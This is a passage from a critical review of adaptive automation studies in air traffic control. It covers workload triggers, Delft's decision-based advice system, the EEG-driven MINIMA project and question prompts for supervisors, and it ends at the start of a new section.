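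Switching without warning may also have hurt performance. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, gave forty novices a similar pair of tasks and had the computer either impose each change or suggest it. During automated periods, they did better on the main task when the computer had suggested the change. Similarly, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on simulated flight tasks and found that voluntary handoffs preserved their understanding of the situation better than forced ones. The aviators' workload rose when displays explained what the automation was doing and why, much as the students' workload had risen with the table.

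### What happened to awareness

*Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) describes a follow-up experiment that tested whether people still understood the traffic. It used a more elaborate version of Multitask, with two airports and instructions such as slowing or holding an aircraft. Eight people worked with every form of automation and by hand. Three times in each half-hour run, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked nine questions about each of the three aircraft that most needed attention.

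People scored higher on perceiving the traffic when automation gathered information for them than they did with manual control or any other form of automation. Automating actions brought no such benefit here, although the AISA team had cited earlier findings that it helps awareness. Comprehension was slightly better in manual periods than in automated ones, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.062).

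The manual periods are the most informative about handing tasks back. People landed more aircraft by hand after automated search or analysis than after automated decisions or actions. Perry and colleagues suggest that people who had relied on the decision aid needed time to resume looking for conflicts themselves. Yet during their manual periods, these people had better gauge scores than people who worked entirely by hand. The researchers attribute this to the aid's advice, which they think had left people with less to do. The scores are equally consistent with people not yet having resumed all the work, but on the gauge alone, this would have looked like a good time to hand the task back.

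The result for automated actions also reversed, from the best manual performance in 2002 to some of the worst in 2005, but the two experiments automated different work. The 2002 version saved a click on each aircraft, while the 2005 version passed every aircraft within 20 NM of the centre to an automated tower, so people no longer handled those aircraft. The work left for the person is therefore a better guide to the effect of automation than the name of the automated stage.

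Unreliable automation makes the loss of awareness more serious. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, an experiment with 72 participants, they took longer to notice a coming collision when the unreliable automation covered later stages than when it only gathered information. Poorer awareness of altitudes and destinations partly explained the delay.

*Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, a fuller account of this research, aimed in part to explore whether controllers' awareness could itself serve as a trigger. But researchers can't freeze live traffic to question controllers, and Perry and colleagues conclude that a trigger would need a way to measure awareness in real time.

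### Changing the traffic during a session

The gauge rule used only the latest minute's score, but a study at NASA's Ames Research Center suggests that what the controller was doing half an hour earlier also matters. *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control* (Edwards, Gabets and colleagues) reported the results for largely manual control. *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control* (Edwards, Martin and colleagues, 2017) compared them with results from a more automated condition.

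Eight retired controllers, with 22 to 31 years of experience, handled simulated traffic descending towards Phoenix or passing overhead. Each 90-minute run had three steady 20-minute periods, with gradual changes between them. Traffic followed either a high-low-high or a low-high-low pattern. Low meant about 12 aircraft and high about 21, according to *Workload and performance in air traffic control*, a presentation of the study by Edwards, Martin and colleagues.

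In the manual condition, controllers detected and solved conflicts and timed the arrivals so that each crossed a set point within 30 seconds of its schedule. In the "arrival manager" condition, software handled conflicts while controllers timed the arrivals and monitored the automation. Software did routine jobs such as handoffs in both conditions. Every three minutes, controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6.

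| Traffic pattern and condition | First period | Middle period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-low-high, manual | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| High-low-high, arrival manager | 3.48 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| Low-high-low, manual | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
| Low-high-low, arrival manager | 2.59 | 3.60 | 3.01 |

Workload ratings followed the number of aircraft closely, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.85, but they began to rise slightly before traffic did and fell slightly after it. Ratings also differed between periods with equal traffic. Under manual control in the low-high-low pattern, controllers rated the second light period significantly higher than the first. They also gave the busy middle period of that pattern a higher average rating than either busy period of the other pattern.

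How much automation helped also depended on the traffic pattern. Software that handled conflicts lowered the peak rating by 0.46 in the low-high-low pattern. In the high-low-high pattern, it made almost no difference in the quiet period, and ratings in the last busy period were slightly higher with it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that controllers with more automation may have needed extra effort to build a picture of the traffic as it increased.

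### Workload and performance came apart

Controllers delivered about 90% of arrivals on time both under manual control and with the arrival manager. The average timing error was 11.9 seconds under manual control and 10.7 seconds with the arrival manager. The automation therefore barely changed performance, though it lowered some workload ratings.

In the high-low-high pattern, delays tended to rise and fall with workload (correlation 0.58 with the arrival manager and 0.39 under manual control). In the low-high-low pattern, delay and workload were almost uncorrelated (−0.10 with the arrival manager and −0.09 under manual control). The largest delays in that pattern came in the last third of the run, when traffic was mostly light.

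Edwards and colleagues suggest an explanation based on theories of attention and arousal. A quiet period after a busy one lets a controller recover, whereas a quiet start may leave the controller bored and under-aroused, so later work feels harder. They also note that delays rose around the conflicts they had built into the traffic. Controllers may have accepted delays to keep aircraft apart, which is the right priority but weakens any link between workload and delay.

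Performance also became less even. Under manual control, the standard deviation of delay was 21.4 seconds in the last part of the high-low-high pattern, compared with about 13 in the other busy phases. The first paper's averages don't reflect this variation because early arrivals cancel out late ones. Average delay in that pattern fell from 13.9 seconds to 7.7 and then to −1.7, which could be mistaken for steady improvement.

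The traffic pattern may not fully explain the ratings. The quiet period in the middle of the high-low-high pattern also followed a busy one, yet its rating was close to that of a quiet start. The last quiet period in the low-high-low pattern came after an hour of work as well as after a peak, so time on the job could account for some of the increase. Fatigue ratings also differed between the patterns before the traffic had changed. Three minutes into the low-high-low runs, controllers averaged 2.63 for fatigue, compared with 2.23 over the whole first period of the high-low-high runs. Edwards and colleagues tested each pattern separately and did not test the difference between them. With eight participants, the study gives a reason to take recent demand into account, but no reliable estimate of how large its effect is.

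### The same reading can call for different action

Suppose two controllers each give an adaptive system a workload rating of 3.3. One has come through a peak and now has 12 aircraft. The other started with 12, has more arriving every minute, and will soon rate the workload at 4. A trigger that uses only the current rating has to treat both controllers the same way.

The second controller needs help soon, while there is still time to get used to it. Taking more tasks away from the first could leave that controller with too little to do, but returning a whole function immediately would also be risky, since timing was worst in the last part of that pattern. It may be better to leave the tasks where they are for a while. The system would need data on whether traffic is rising or falling, how long ago it last peaked, and how long the controller has been working.

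A simple traffic count would not solve this, because it would return tasks as soon as the number of aircraft fell, when controllers' ratings in the low-high-low runs were still raised. A trigger based on workload would have missed much of the variation in delay, because workload and delay were almost unrelated in those runs. Edwards and colleagues advise supervisors that controllers' limits may depend on the demand that came before. They kept the amount of automation the same throughout each run, so they did not test any rule for changing it, and they leave adaptive automation to future research.

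### How well the findings carry over

Evidence from other studies on the effect of recent demand is mixed, and Kim describes past results as inconsistent in *Effective Connectivity Based ACT-R Modeling of Workload Transition in Multitasking*. *Hysteresis in mental workload and task performance*, a driving-simulator study that also used a low-high-low pattern, reported a contrary finding. Workload showed no carry-over after demand fell, although earlier demand did affect it within the busy period.

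There is better evidence that the order of events affects how professional controllers rate a session afterwards. In *Exploring the Peak-End Effects in Air Traffic Controllers’ Mental Workload Ratings*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had 20 controllers work through simulated scenarios. The controllers reported more workload when a scenario had a higher peak or a busier end. Another 43 controllers, asked to predict their workload in the same scenarios, expected the peak to affect it but not the end. The higher ratings could reflect how people remember and judge effort, and don't necessarily mean that the controllers had less capacity left.

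Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies from several fields and found that, compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved performance by about a third of one. Triggers based on a person's state worked best, and those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. The gauge rule falls between the two because it used performance on one task to infer workload on another.

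The Multitask results are a weak guide to how much automation would help in a control centre. The students did not talk to pilots or consult colleagues, and they lacked the methods experienced controllers use to keep workload down. They also spent much of their time searching through a small window, so automating the search saved time that a controller with a full radar display does not lose. The finding that a support tool can add work is more likely to apply in a control centre, because controllers also have to read and judge what a tool shows them.

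The retired controllers in the Ames study had those methods, and the traffic was much more realistic. But they came from the control centre in Oakland, California, and worked an Albuquerque sector with a day and a half of training. The changes in traffic were gradual and expected, so the results provide little evidence about a sudden surge.

Kaber and colleagues describe an older but more relevant experiment from 1997, in which Hilburn's team had experienced controllers handle simulated airport arrivals with a tool that predicted conflicts and advised on solutions. Workload rose least when the tool was available only in heavy traffic, rather than all the time or never. So automating decisions can help people who know the job, even though it did little for the students. Traffic levels determined when the tool was available, and the experiment did not establish whether switching it based on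 a measure of the controller's own state would have been better timed.

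## The Delft experiment: offering help when decisions get worse

Triggers based on the gauge score in the NASA-funded experiments or the traffic level in Hilburn's are reactive, so help arrives after work has built up, when the controller has the least time to make sense of that help. The same is true of triggers based on body signals, such as the brain activity in the MINIMA Project's *Evaluation Results*. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested an anticipatory trigger at Delft University of Technology. Their software scored each instruction the controller gave and offered help when too many instructions created new conflicts, because those conflicts would soon add work.

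The idea rests on evidence that controllers cause some of their own workload. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017), the first report on the experiment, cites a study of short-term conflict alerts in real operations. In half of cases, the controller's response to an alert set off further alerts. In a simulator study the paper also cites, participants introduced at least one extra conflict in 120 of 400 runs. A busy controller tends to take the quickest way out of the nearest conflict without checking where the turn will lead. If it leads towards a third aircraft, the controller soon has another conflict and even less time to solve it. IJtsma and colleagues call such a decision "self-complicating".

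### How the system scores a decision

The software projects every aircraft forward in a straight line and works out how close each pair will come and when. A pair is in the "critical area" if the two aircraft are due to pass within 5 NM of each other in the next five minutes. Each time the controller gives an instruction, the software compares the number of pairs in the critical area before and after it, and a drop means the instruction was good.

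Some conflicts have no harmless solution, so the software also calculates four alternatives, turning either aircraft left or right. It records a decision as self-complicating only if the controller's instruction raises the count more than the best alternative would have.

Suppose two pairs of aircraft are in the critical area. The controller turns an aircraft right, which resolves one conflict but puts the aircraft on course to pass too close to two others, so the count rises from two to three. The software records a self-complicating decision if turning the other aircraft left would have reduced the count to one, but records nothing if every alternative would also have raised it to three.

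The score covers only instructions. A controller who overlooks a conflict gives no instruction, so they get no bad score and have to rely on the ordinary conflict alerts.

Extra support appears once the controller has made a set number of decisions that complicate their own work. Even if this threshold is one, the support comes after the decision that caused the trouble. The trigger is still anticipatory because the new conflict may be several minutes away, so most of the extra work has yet to arrive.

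### What appears on the screen, and when it goes

The system has two levels of support, making it simpler than the explicit modes Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues specify for CODA, a digital assistant for controllers. At the low level, the controller does everything by hand and gets a visual warning 130 seconds before two aircraft lose separation, then a visual and audible one at 60 seconds.

At the high level, the system also advises on how to solve conflicts. A sound and a bar on the screen signal the switch to this level, and the display highlights the aircraft in any conflict the controller has just created. Advice appears in a pop-up window with a 15-second countdown. The controller can accept or reject it, and if the controller does neither before the countdown ends, the system carries out the advice. This is level 6 on the National Research Council's scale of automation.

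To choose its advice, the software gives each of the four possible turns a cost and picks the cheapest:

*C* = *w*₁*t* + *w*₂|Δ*ψ*| + *w*₃*d* + *w*₄*v* + *w*₅Δ*N*

Here *t* is the time until the two aircraft are closest, *d* is the distance between them at that moment, |Δ*ψ*| is the size of the turn, *v* is airspeed, and Δ*N* is the change in the number of pairs in the critical area. A short *t* matters because the controller must watch the pair until they start to move apart. The weights differ between types of conflict, and IJtsma and colleagues tuned them to reproduce what controllers usually do. For example, controllers turn a faster aircraft around a slower one when overtaking, and turn the slower one behind the faster when paths cross.

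The high level lasts 30 seconds. After that no new advice appears, though advice already on the screen stays until the controller answers it or it expires. Kaber and colleagues' gauge rule instead returned the task only when the student's score had recovered. A fixed time is less risky here because the controller directs the traffic throughout and loses only the advice. But the advice can disappear while the conflict that prompted it remains. IJtsma and colleagues chose 30 seconds from trials before the experiment, and they say the rule for withdrawing support needs the same study as the rule for offering it.

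### The experiment

Eighteen students and staff from Delft's aerospace faculty took part, with an average age of 27. None was a professional controller, but all had some experience of air traffic control from courses and earlier experiments. The researchers excluded the data of two people who performed much worse than the rest. This is a common precaution, but those two may have had the most to gain from the system.

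The simulated sector measured about 90 by 90 NM and held around 11 aircraft at a time, in three streams that crossed at two points. Every aircraft flew at flight level 290, and participants could change only headings, using a mouse and keyboard instead of a radio. The researchers built nine conflicts into the traffic and placed the crossings so that a careless solution at one would cause trouble at the other. Each run lasted 15 minutes, at twice normal speed.

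After eight training runs, each person did four measured runs, with thresholds of one, two and three and with no advice. The traffic was the same each time, but the researchers rotated the map so that participants would not recognise it. The software also handled the traffic once alone as a baseline. Participants rated their workload every minute, and after each run they filled in NASA-TLX and a scale for how acceptable they found the system.

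### What a lower threshold changed

With a threshold of one, the advice was available for 24% of the run on average, or about three and a half minutes. Higher thresholds reduced this significantly.

| Self-complicating decisions needed to bring up advice | Median conflict alerts per run | Median acceptance rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 7.5 |
| Two | 2 | 7 |
| Three | 2 | 8 |
| No advice in this run | 2 | – |

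There were significantly fewer conflict alerts at the lowest threshold than in each of the other three conditions. Participants also caused the fewest new conflicts at that threshold, about eight on average, while the software working alone caused three. The fall in alerts is better evidence of safety than the fall in new conflicts, because the trigger counts new conflicts and the advice is meant to prevent them. Two aircraft lost separation only once in the experiment, in a run with the lowest threshold, after the participant had rejected the system's advice.

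IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of the extra conflicts at the lowest threshold to rejected advice. Rejected advice can't fully explain them, because the advice appeared only after a decision had created a conflict.

Efficiency improved in one respect, as participants needed significantly fewer heading changes with a threshold of one than with a threshold of three or no advice. On average, they needed nine more than the software, which handled the traffic with 16. Participants also had to click to accept or reject advice, so their total number of clicks stayed about the same. Extra distance flown fell slightly and inconsistently.

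Workload hardly changed between thresholds. The ratings given every minute were slightly but not significantly lower with lower thresholds, and the NASA-TLX totals showed no pattern. At the two lower thresholds, mental demand fell slightly while effort and frustration rose, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the totals. IJtsma and colleagues point out that this could be a problem for physiological triggers, which cannot distinguish one source of workload from another.

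Acceptance is harder to judge. According to the 2022 paper's abstract, more support increased frustration and decreased acceptance, but the drop in acceptance ratings was far from significant (p = 0.574), and participants accepted about 85% of the advice. Their comments are stronger evidence. Participants felt the system helped, but many complained that it interfered with their own plans, particularly at the low and medium thresholds. IJtsma and colleagues describe occasional "fights" between participant and automation.

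With only 16 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in workload. Ratings also varied a lot, because an early decision changed the traffic for the rest of the run. A larger gap is that no participant worked with a reactive trigger or with advice available all the time. People caused fewer problems when they got more advice, but the results do not show that timing the advice by decision quality works better than timing it by a traffic count or switching it on at random for a quarter of the run.

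### A poor decision or an unfinished plan

The trigger assumes that a poor decision leads to a more complex situation, and that complexity leads to overload. The experiment gave reasons to doubt both assumptions.

Participants often deliberately put aircraft on conflicting courses. They told the researchers they had seen the later conflict and meant to turn one of the aircraft again before it mattered. Some were thinking two or three instructions ahead. The software treated each instruction as final, so it scored the first part of a plan as a mistake and then offered a different solution. AISA's software had the same limitation when assessing whether a controller was dealing with a conflict.

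There is a reasonable case for the trigger, because a new conflict has to be solved whether the controller created it by accident or on purpose. The score could therefore predict future work without revealing anything about the controller's state of mind. The median run without advice also produced two alerts, which suggests that people were sometimes late with the second turn or had forgotten it. But someone who has already decided on the second turn has little left to work out, and advice then gives them another proposal to read and compare with their plan. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, notes that checking a machine's solution can take a controller as long as finding one, or longer.

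Complexity was also only weakly linked to workload. IJtsma and colleagues measured complexity as the share of possible heading and speed changes that would cause a conflict, and found that it explained only about 10% of the variation in workload ratings. Preventing complexity would then do little to reduce the workload people felt, which may partly explain why the ratings barely changed.

Inexperience could also produce poor decisions. During training, the researchers took a run that did not trigger the advice as a sign that the participant had learned the task, and they suggest using the system to train novices. If the number of poor decisions also reflects skill, a high number does not necessarily mean that the controller is overloaded. An experienced controller may also be close to the limit but still make good decisions, and so would get no help.

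Differences in strategy are a separate problem. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers and trainees solve the same conflict four times. Six always dealt with only one of the two aircraft, but four chose one aircraft and two chose the other. Four people instructed both aircraft, which none of the Delft system's four alternatives allows for. The Delft rule counts such preferences as errors only if they create new conflicts, so they matter less for the trigger than for the advice that follows. Controllers may reject even advice that matches their own method. In an earlier study that Westin and colleagues describe, controllers believed the advisories came from a machine and rejected 25% of those that replayed their own solutions.

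Later work with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden suggests that personalised advice will not fix this easily. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, which way, and how much room they left, even when the same conflict came up again. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with advice based on their own or their colleagues' solutions than with advice from a program that looked for an optimal one. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the program's advice.

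### Leaving the decision to the controller

IJtsma and colleagues conclude that adaptive decision support will be problematic unless software gets better at inferring people's intentions. They expect professionals to have more elaborate plans than their participants did, which would make the frustration worse. An adaptable system seems more realistic to them. They think it may be more fruitful for adaptive systems to help controllers integrate information, for example by displaying the aircraft pairs in the critical area, and to leave every decision to the controllers.

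Another Delft experiment provides some evidence for this. In *Solution Space Decision Support for Reducing Controller Workload in Route Merging Task*, Mercado Velasco, Borst and colleagues (2021) gave 12 people a diagram of the speeds and headings that would keep an aircraft clear of others. Participants gave significantly fewer commands and reported significantly lower workload, though the professionals used the diagram more cautiously. This was a preliminary experiment with a different task, so it doesn't show which kind of support is better. Information also doesn't always help, as the table of aircraft in Kaber and colleagues' experiment showed. The Delft diagram may have avoided that problem because people could pick a safe heading and issue it in the same place.

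A similar display is now in service. TU Delft (2024) reports that EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced LORD, a tool based on the university's research, in March 2024. It shows which combinations of heading and level will be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes, according to de Rooij, and highlights the aircraft that block the others. The controller still makes the decision, so the tool doesn't need to estimate overload or have a rule for handing the decision back.

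## MINIMA: returning tasks to keep a supervising controller alert

Participants in the Delft experiment got advice when their own decisions were about to create extra work. In a highly automated sector, the controller may have almost nothing to do, which raises the question of whether the machine should hand back work that it could do itself. MINIMA (Mitigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation), a European project led by the German Aerospace Center, built and tested a system that hands tasks back.

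### An arrival sector that mostly runs itself

The MINIMA team simulated the airspace around a large airport as it might work in twenty years or more. *MINIMA project* (Berberian, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2017) describes a sector in which each aircraft's flight computer agrees a timed trajectory with an arrival manager, software that puts the arrivals in order. The aircraft then descends and slows down without instructions from the controller. The software guarantees conflict-free trajectories only where the streams of arrivals merge. Elsewhere, two arrivals can still come too close, an arrival can conflict with a departure, or an aircraft can stray from its trajectory. One controller has to watch for these rare events.

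People do this kind of watching badly, as they did in Mackworth's experiment. Berberian and colleagues cite an experiment in which controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, aircraft kept themselves apart, and controllers who only monitored them detected far fewer conflicts when traffic was heavy. Berberian and colleagues blame boredom and complacency, which is the tendency to check a machine less once you trust it. Both get worse as the automation gets more reliable.

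Returning tasks is meant to keep the controller engaged enough to notice a problem and deal with it, so a task may be worth returning even if the machine would do it better. Returned tasks address boredom more than complacency, because a controller doesn't learn how often the software misses a conflict by accepting a few aircraft by hand.

Some of the MINIMA researchers had already used brain signals to deal with overload. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) had twelve student controllers work manually until a workload index passed a threshold, which turned automation on. MINIMA instead starts with automation on and reduces it when the controller's alertness falls.

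### From brain signals to a change of level

MINIMA's system, the Vigilance and Attention Controller, uses two sensors. Fifteen electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and software uses this recording to estimate how alert the air traffic controller is. An eye tracker on the desk records which aircraft the controller has looked at.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, explain the calculation. The software corrects for blinks, discards stretches of signal that movement has distorted, and cuts the rest into overlapping two-second pieces. In each piece it measures the strength of the signal in three frequency bands: theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (above 12). The exact limits differ between people, so the software sets them from a one-minute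 recording with the eyes closed. It then computes

*y* = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ + *b*

where each *f*ᵢ is the strength of one frequency at one electrode, and the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b* come from a calibration for that controller. A value near 1 means high vigilance and a value near 0 means low vigilance. A 30-second average of *y* gives the vigilance score.

For the calibration, each controller watched automated traffic for 15 minutes. In the third minute an experimenter asked how many aircraft the controller had, and in the fifth, the altitude of the lowest aircraft approaching the runway. The software used the first five minutes as its example of high vigilance and the last five as its example of low vigilance. These labels were based on elapsed time, and nobody checked whether the controllers were noticing less by the end. Any other change over the 15 minutes, such as controllers getting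 used to the electrodes, could therefore be scored as low vigilance.

The same problem affects the main evidence that the score works. In a preliminary trial with five controllers, the software distinguished the first five minutes of a 20-minute run from the last five with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The brain signals were also inconsistent. Ohneiser, Kraemer and colleagues (2018) had 13 students press a key whenever a red circle appeared. The students reacted more slowly in the second ten minutes, and both theta and beta activity fell over parts of the brain. In the five controllers, theta also fell over time, but beta at the front of the head rose. Berberian and colleagues had expected theta to rise as people became less alert. Calibrating the system to each person is a sensible response, but a score of 0.4 may then describe different states in two controllers.

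The software reviews the scores every five minutes. If they have been mostly low and automation is high, it switches to the lower level of automation. If they have been high, it restores the higher level and takes the tasks back. Ohneiser and colleagues also wanted automation to increase again only after a minimum time and when the controller's gaze was reasonably well directed. The five-minute interval limits rapid switching, but a lapse can last almost that long before the system responds. The system can slow a gradual decline in alertness, but it will usually respond too late to help a controller who is already missing a conflict.

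### What the controller gets back

The project planned three levels of automation, but the evaluation used only the highest and the lowest. Di Flumeri and colleagues list the differences.

| Task or display | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an arriving aircraft | Automatic | By hand |
| Messages about instructions that are due | No action needed | Controller has to act |
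| Conflict predicted within 60 seconds | Software solves it | Software highlights the aircraft, controller acts |
| Aircraft off its trajectory or schedule | Software solves it | Software highlights the aircraft, controller acts |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at | No highlight | Highlight after it has flown 1.5 NM |
| Spacing between landing aircraft | Hidden | On display |
| Questions about the traffic | Off | On |
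| Size of the sector | Standard | Larger |

An aircraft flying at 180 knots covers 1.5 NM in 30 seconds, so the eye-tracking standard requires more frequent checks than en-route controllers make, which is about one a minute.

The lower level combines returned work with extra information, questions and more airspace. If it improves alertness, there is no way to tell which change was responsible. It also makes all these changes at once, just after the system has judged the controller inattentive.

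Some of the ideas came from a workshop with four controllers. In one, the controller would confirm each descent or speed change before the aircraft made it, and would have to guide the aircraft by hand if they did not confirm it. In others, the controller would use the spare time to offer a better service, by swapping the landing order of two flights at their airline's request or giving pilots extra information about the weather or their parking position.

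### The evaluation

Fifteen controllers from ENAV, the Italian air navigation service provider, came to a University of Bologna laboratory in November 2017. The MINIMA Project excluded one because the software crashed repeatedly during training and another who had joined as a late substitute and missed the training session, which left 13.

After a 45-minute training run, each controller did two more 45-minute runs in random order. Automation stayed high throughout the baseline run, while in the other run the system adjusted it based on the vigilance score. Each run had about 100 aircraft and used two runways and traffic based on Munich airport. The team told controllers to step in only if two aircraft were about to lose separation, and built one such case into each run. Controllers learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

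The vigilance figures below come from Di Flumeri and colleagues and the others from the project's own report.

| Measure | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.0023 |
| Share of time at low vigilance | 60% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 37.7 | 43.1 | 0.553 |
| Conflict-free time, low-vigilance periods | 89% | 91% | 0.050 (both periods together) |
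| Conflict-free time, high-vigilance periods | 97% | 82% | |

Only the two vigilance results are significant. Di Flumeri and colleagues report on 14 controllers instead of 13 and use a different statistical test. The project's report gives a much higher *p* of 0.042 for the average score, though its result for time at low vigilance is about as strong as theirs. Vigilance fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes of the baseline run and by 21.4% in the adaptive run, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

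### Did controllers become more alert?

The vigilance result is partly circular because the same score triggered the change of level and was used to judge whether the change had worked. A score that responded to activity instead of alertness would rise whenever the controller had more to do. Ohneiser and colleagues left alpha activity out of their results because it overlaps with a rhythm that changes when people move, but the final score included alpha from the central and rear scalp. Controllers who used the mouse more might therefore have scored higher without noticing more of the traffic. Four of the article's authors also worked for BrainSigns, the company that developed the scoring method, which makes an independent test more desirable.

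Eye tracking showed that controllers looked at new aircraft significantly sooner in the adaptive run (*p* = 0.045). During periods of high vigilance, the average delay before the first look was 249 seconds, compared with 354 in the baseline run. These delays seem very long, though aircraft appeared on the display before they reached the controller's airspace. But the lower level of automation also enlarged that airspace and highlighted neglected aircraft, and either change could have led controllers to look sooner even if they were no more alert.

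Controllers also made fewer fixations per second in the adaptive run (*p* = 0.034). The project had predicted this and interprets it as a sign of more careful looking, but concedes that more fixations might seem to indicate more active monitoring. Because the result can be interpreted either way, it adds little evidence.

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a later article on the vigilance measure, also reports on 14 ENAV controllers in this kind of simulation. The controllers' average age and the laboratory are also the same, so the article probably describes the same people and does not count as a replication.

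### More work, but not better control

MINIMA's researchers hoped that workload would go up, which is unusual for a workload study. Average workload rose by about five points, but with 13 people who differed widely, this could easily be chance. Controllers' ratings of their mind wandering, from a separate questionnaire, did not change significantly either. The project's summary still lists a more demanding and less frustrating task among its core results, although average frustration was practically the same in the two runs, at 9.1 and 9.0.

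Controllers tended to keep aircraft properly separated for less of the time in the adaptive run, and they did worst in the periods when their vigilance scores were high. The difference fell just short of significance, but it was in the opposite direction to the one intended. The project team advises great caution about this result, because some controllers believed that the simulator was ignoring their instructions and may have stopped giving them. Later checks showed that it had carried out every instruction, but the aircraft were already descending continuously, so an instruction to descend made little visible difference.

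This is a fair reason to distrust the figures, but it does not resolve the problem with the concept. A controller who has watched automated traffic for twenty minutes may well have forgotten how quickly aircraft respond to an instruction, and a system that returns control has to allow for that. Some conflicts may also have lasted longer simply because the software stopped solving them at the lower level.

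Later accounts of the project are more favourable than its data justify. Di Flumeri and colleagues write that they could not measure controllers' performance, yet they state in their abstract that performance measures confirmed the results. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists improved safety and performance among MINIMA's benefits, but the evaluation does not support that claim.

The evaluation also had no condition in which the level of automation changed at random. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect that random changes would also limit the decline in vigilance, though less effectively. If changing the level on a timer worked nearly as well, controllers would not need to wear electrodes. The automation also never failed completely, so the evaluation did not test whether controllers who had been doing some of the work were better prepared to take over all of it.

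### Asking questions instead of returning work

A group at Delft did test a failure, using a system that kept supervisors thinking about the traffic without giving them any of it to control. *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) describes the Task Engagement Tool, a window beside the radar screen that shows a yes-or-no question every 100 seconds. The supervisor has 30 seconds to answer, and a counter shows the number of right and wrong answers.

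The easier set of questions covered what was on the screen and what it meant, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. The harder set covered meaning and prediction, for example whether one aircraft would have to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third.

Eight staff and students took part, none of them professional controllers. They supervised software that fully controlled a simulated en-route sector with about 12 aircraft at a time, all at the same level. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation and the questions stopped, and the participant had to control the traffic manually, with four conflicts still to come. Each participant experienced both timings with both sets of questions.

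Workload jumped after the failure, but significantly less when participants had been answering the harder questions. The benefit was clearest after the long period of supervision. Part of it may be an artefact, since harder questions could make the jump smaller by raising workload before the failure. But the first rating after the takeover also differed significantly between the two sets.

But participants did not control the traffic any better. The type of question had no significant effect on how close aircraft came to each other, how long conflict alerts lasted or how many instructions participants gave. Nobody lost separation in any condition, so there was little room for improvement on the most important measure. Participants also found some of the harder questions unclear and guessed the answers. Because everyone answered questions of one kind or the other, the trial can't show whether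 asking questions is better than asking none.

### Practice or busywork

Controllers could reasonably object to both systems. A controller who knows that the software can accept an aircraft will see little point in clicking to accept it, and is not looking for conflicts while clicking. Some of the Delft participants made this complaint. Those who experienced an early failure first found the questions more useful but also more annoying, probably because they were now trying to watch the automation closely and the questions kept interrupting them. Kim and colleagues accept that their tool is too distracting for operational use and suggest using it to train controllers instead.

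The best reply is that controllers need practice to be ready to take over. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions exercises a supervisor's knowledge of the traffic but not the skill of controlling it, and they recommend looking for ways to let supervisors practise manual control. Their results fit this explanation, since participants found the takeover easier but performed no better. On this view, MINIMA was right to return real tasks. But its controllers did those tasks for short periods within a single 45-minute run, which is far too little to show whether doing them preserves skill over months or years.

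The objection that returned tasks are busywork applies to some tasks more than others. Confirming a descent that the software has already planned is close to busywork, because the controller can do it without thinking about the other traffic. Sequencing a stream of arrivals uses the judgement the controller would need if the automation failed, and an airline's request to swap two flights provides a real reason to change the sequence. Enlarging the sector also gives the controller real work, but it adds aircraft the controller has not been following.

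Returning real tasks can add errors, because the controller will sometimes do them worse than the machine. To take invented figures, suppose the automation fails once in 1,000 hours, and a controller who has kept in practice makes half an error fewer, on average, during each failure. Returning tasks then prevents one error in 2,000 hours. If the controller has the tasks for a third of the time, this is worthwhile only if manual work adds less than one equally serious error in about 670 hours. With automation ten times as reliable, the limit becomes one in about 6,700 hours. More reliable automation therefore makes supervisors less attentive but is also harder to justify switching off. MINIMA's conflict figures suggest that the harm from manual work may not be small, and the project never measured the benefit.

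## Taking over when automation fails or reaches its limits

The supervisors in Delft got an alarm when their automation failed. In operational use there may be no alarm, and the controller may be fresh or already struggling. If software could predict how well the controller would cope, it could change the division of tasks before anything went wrong.

### Ratings made minutes before a failure

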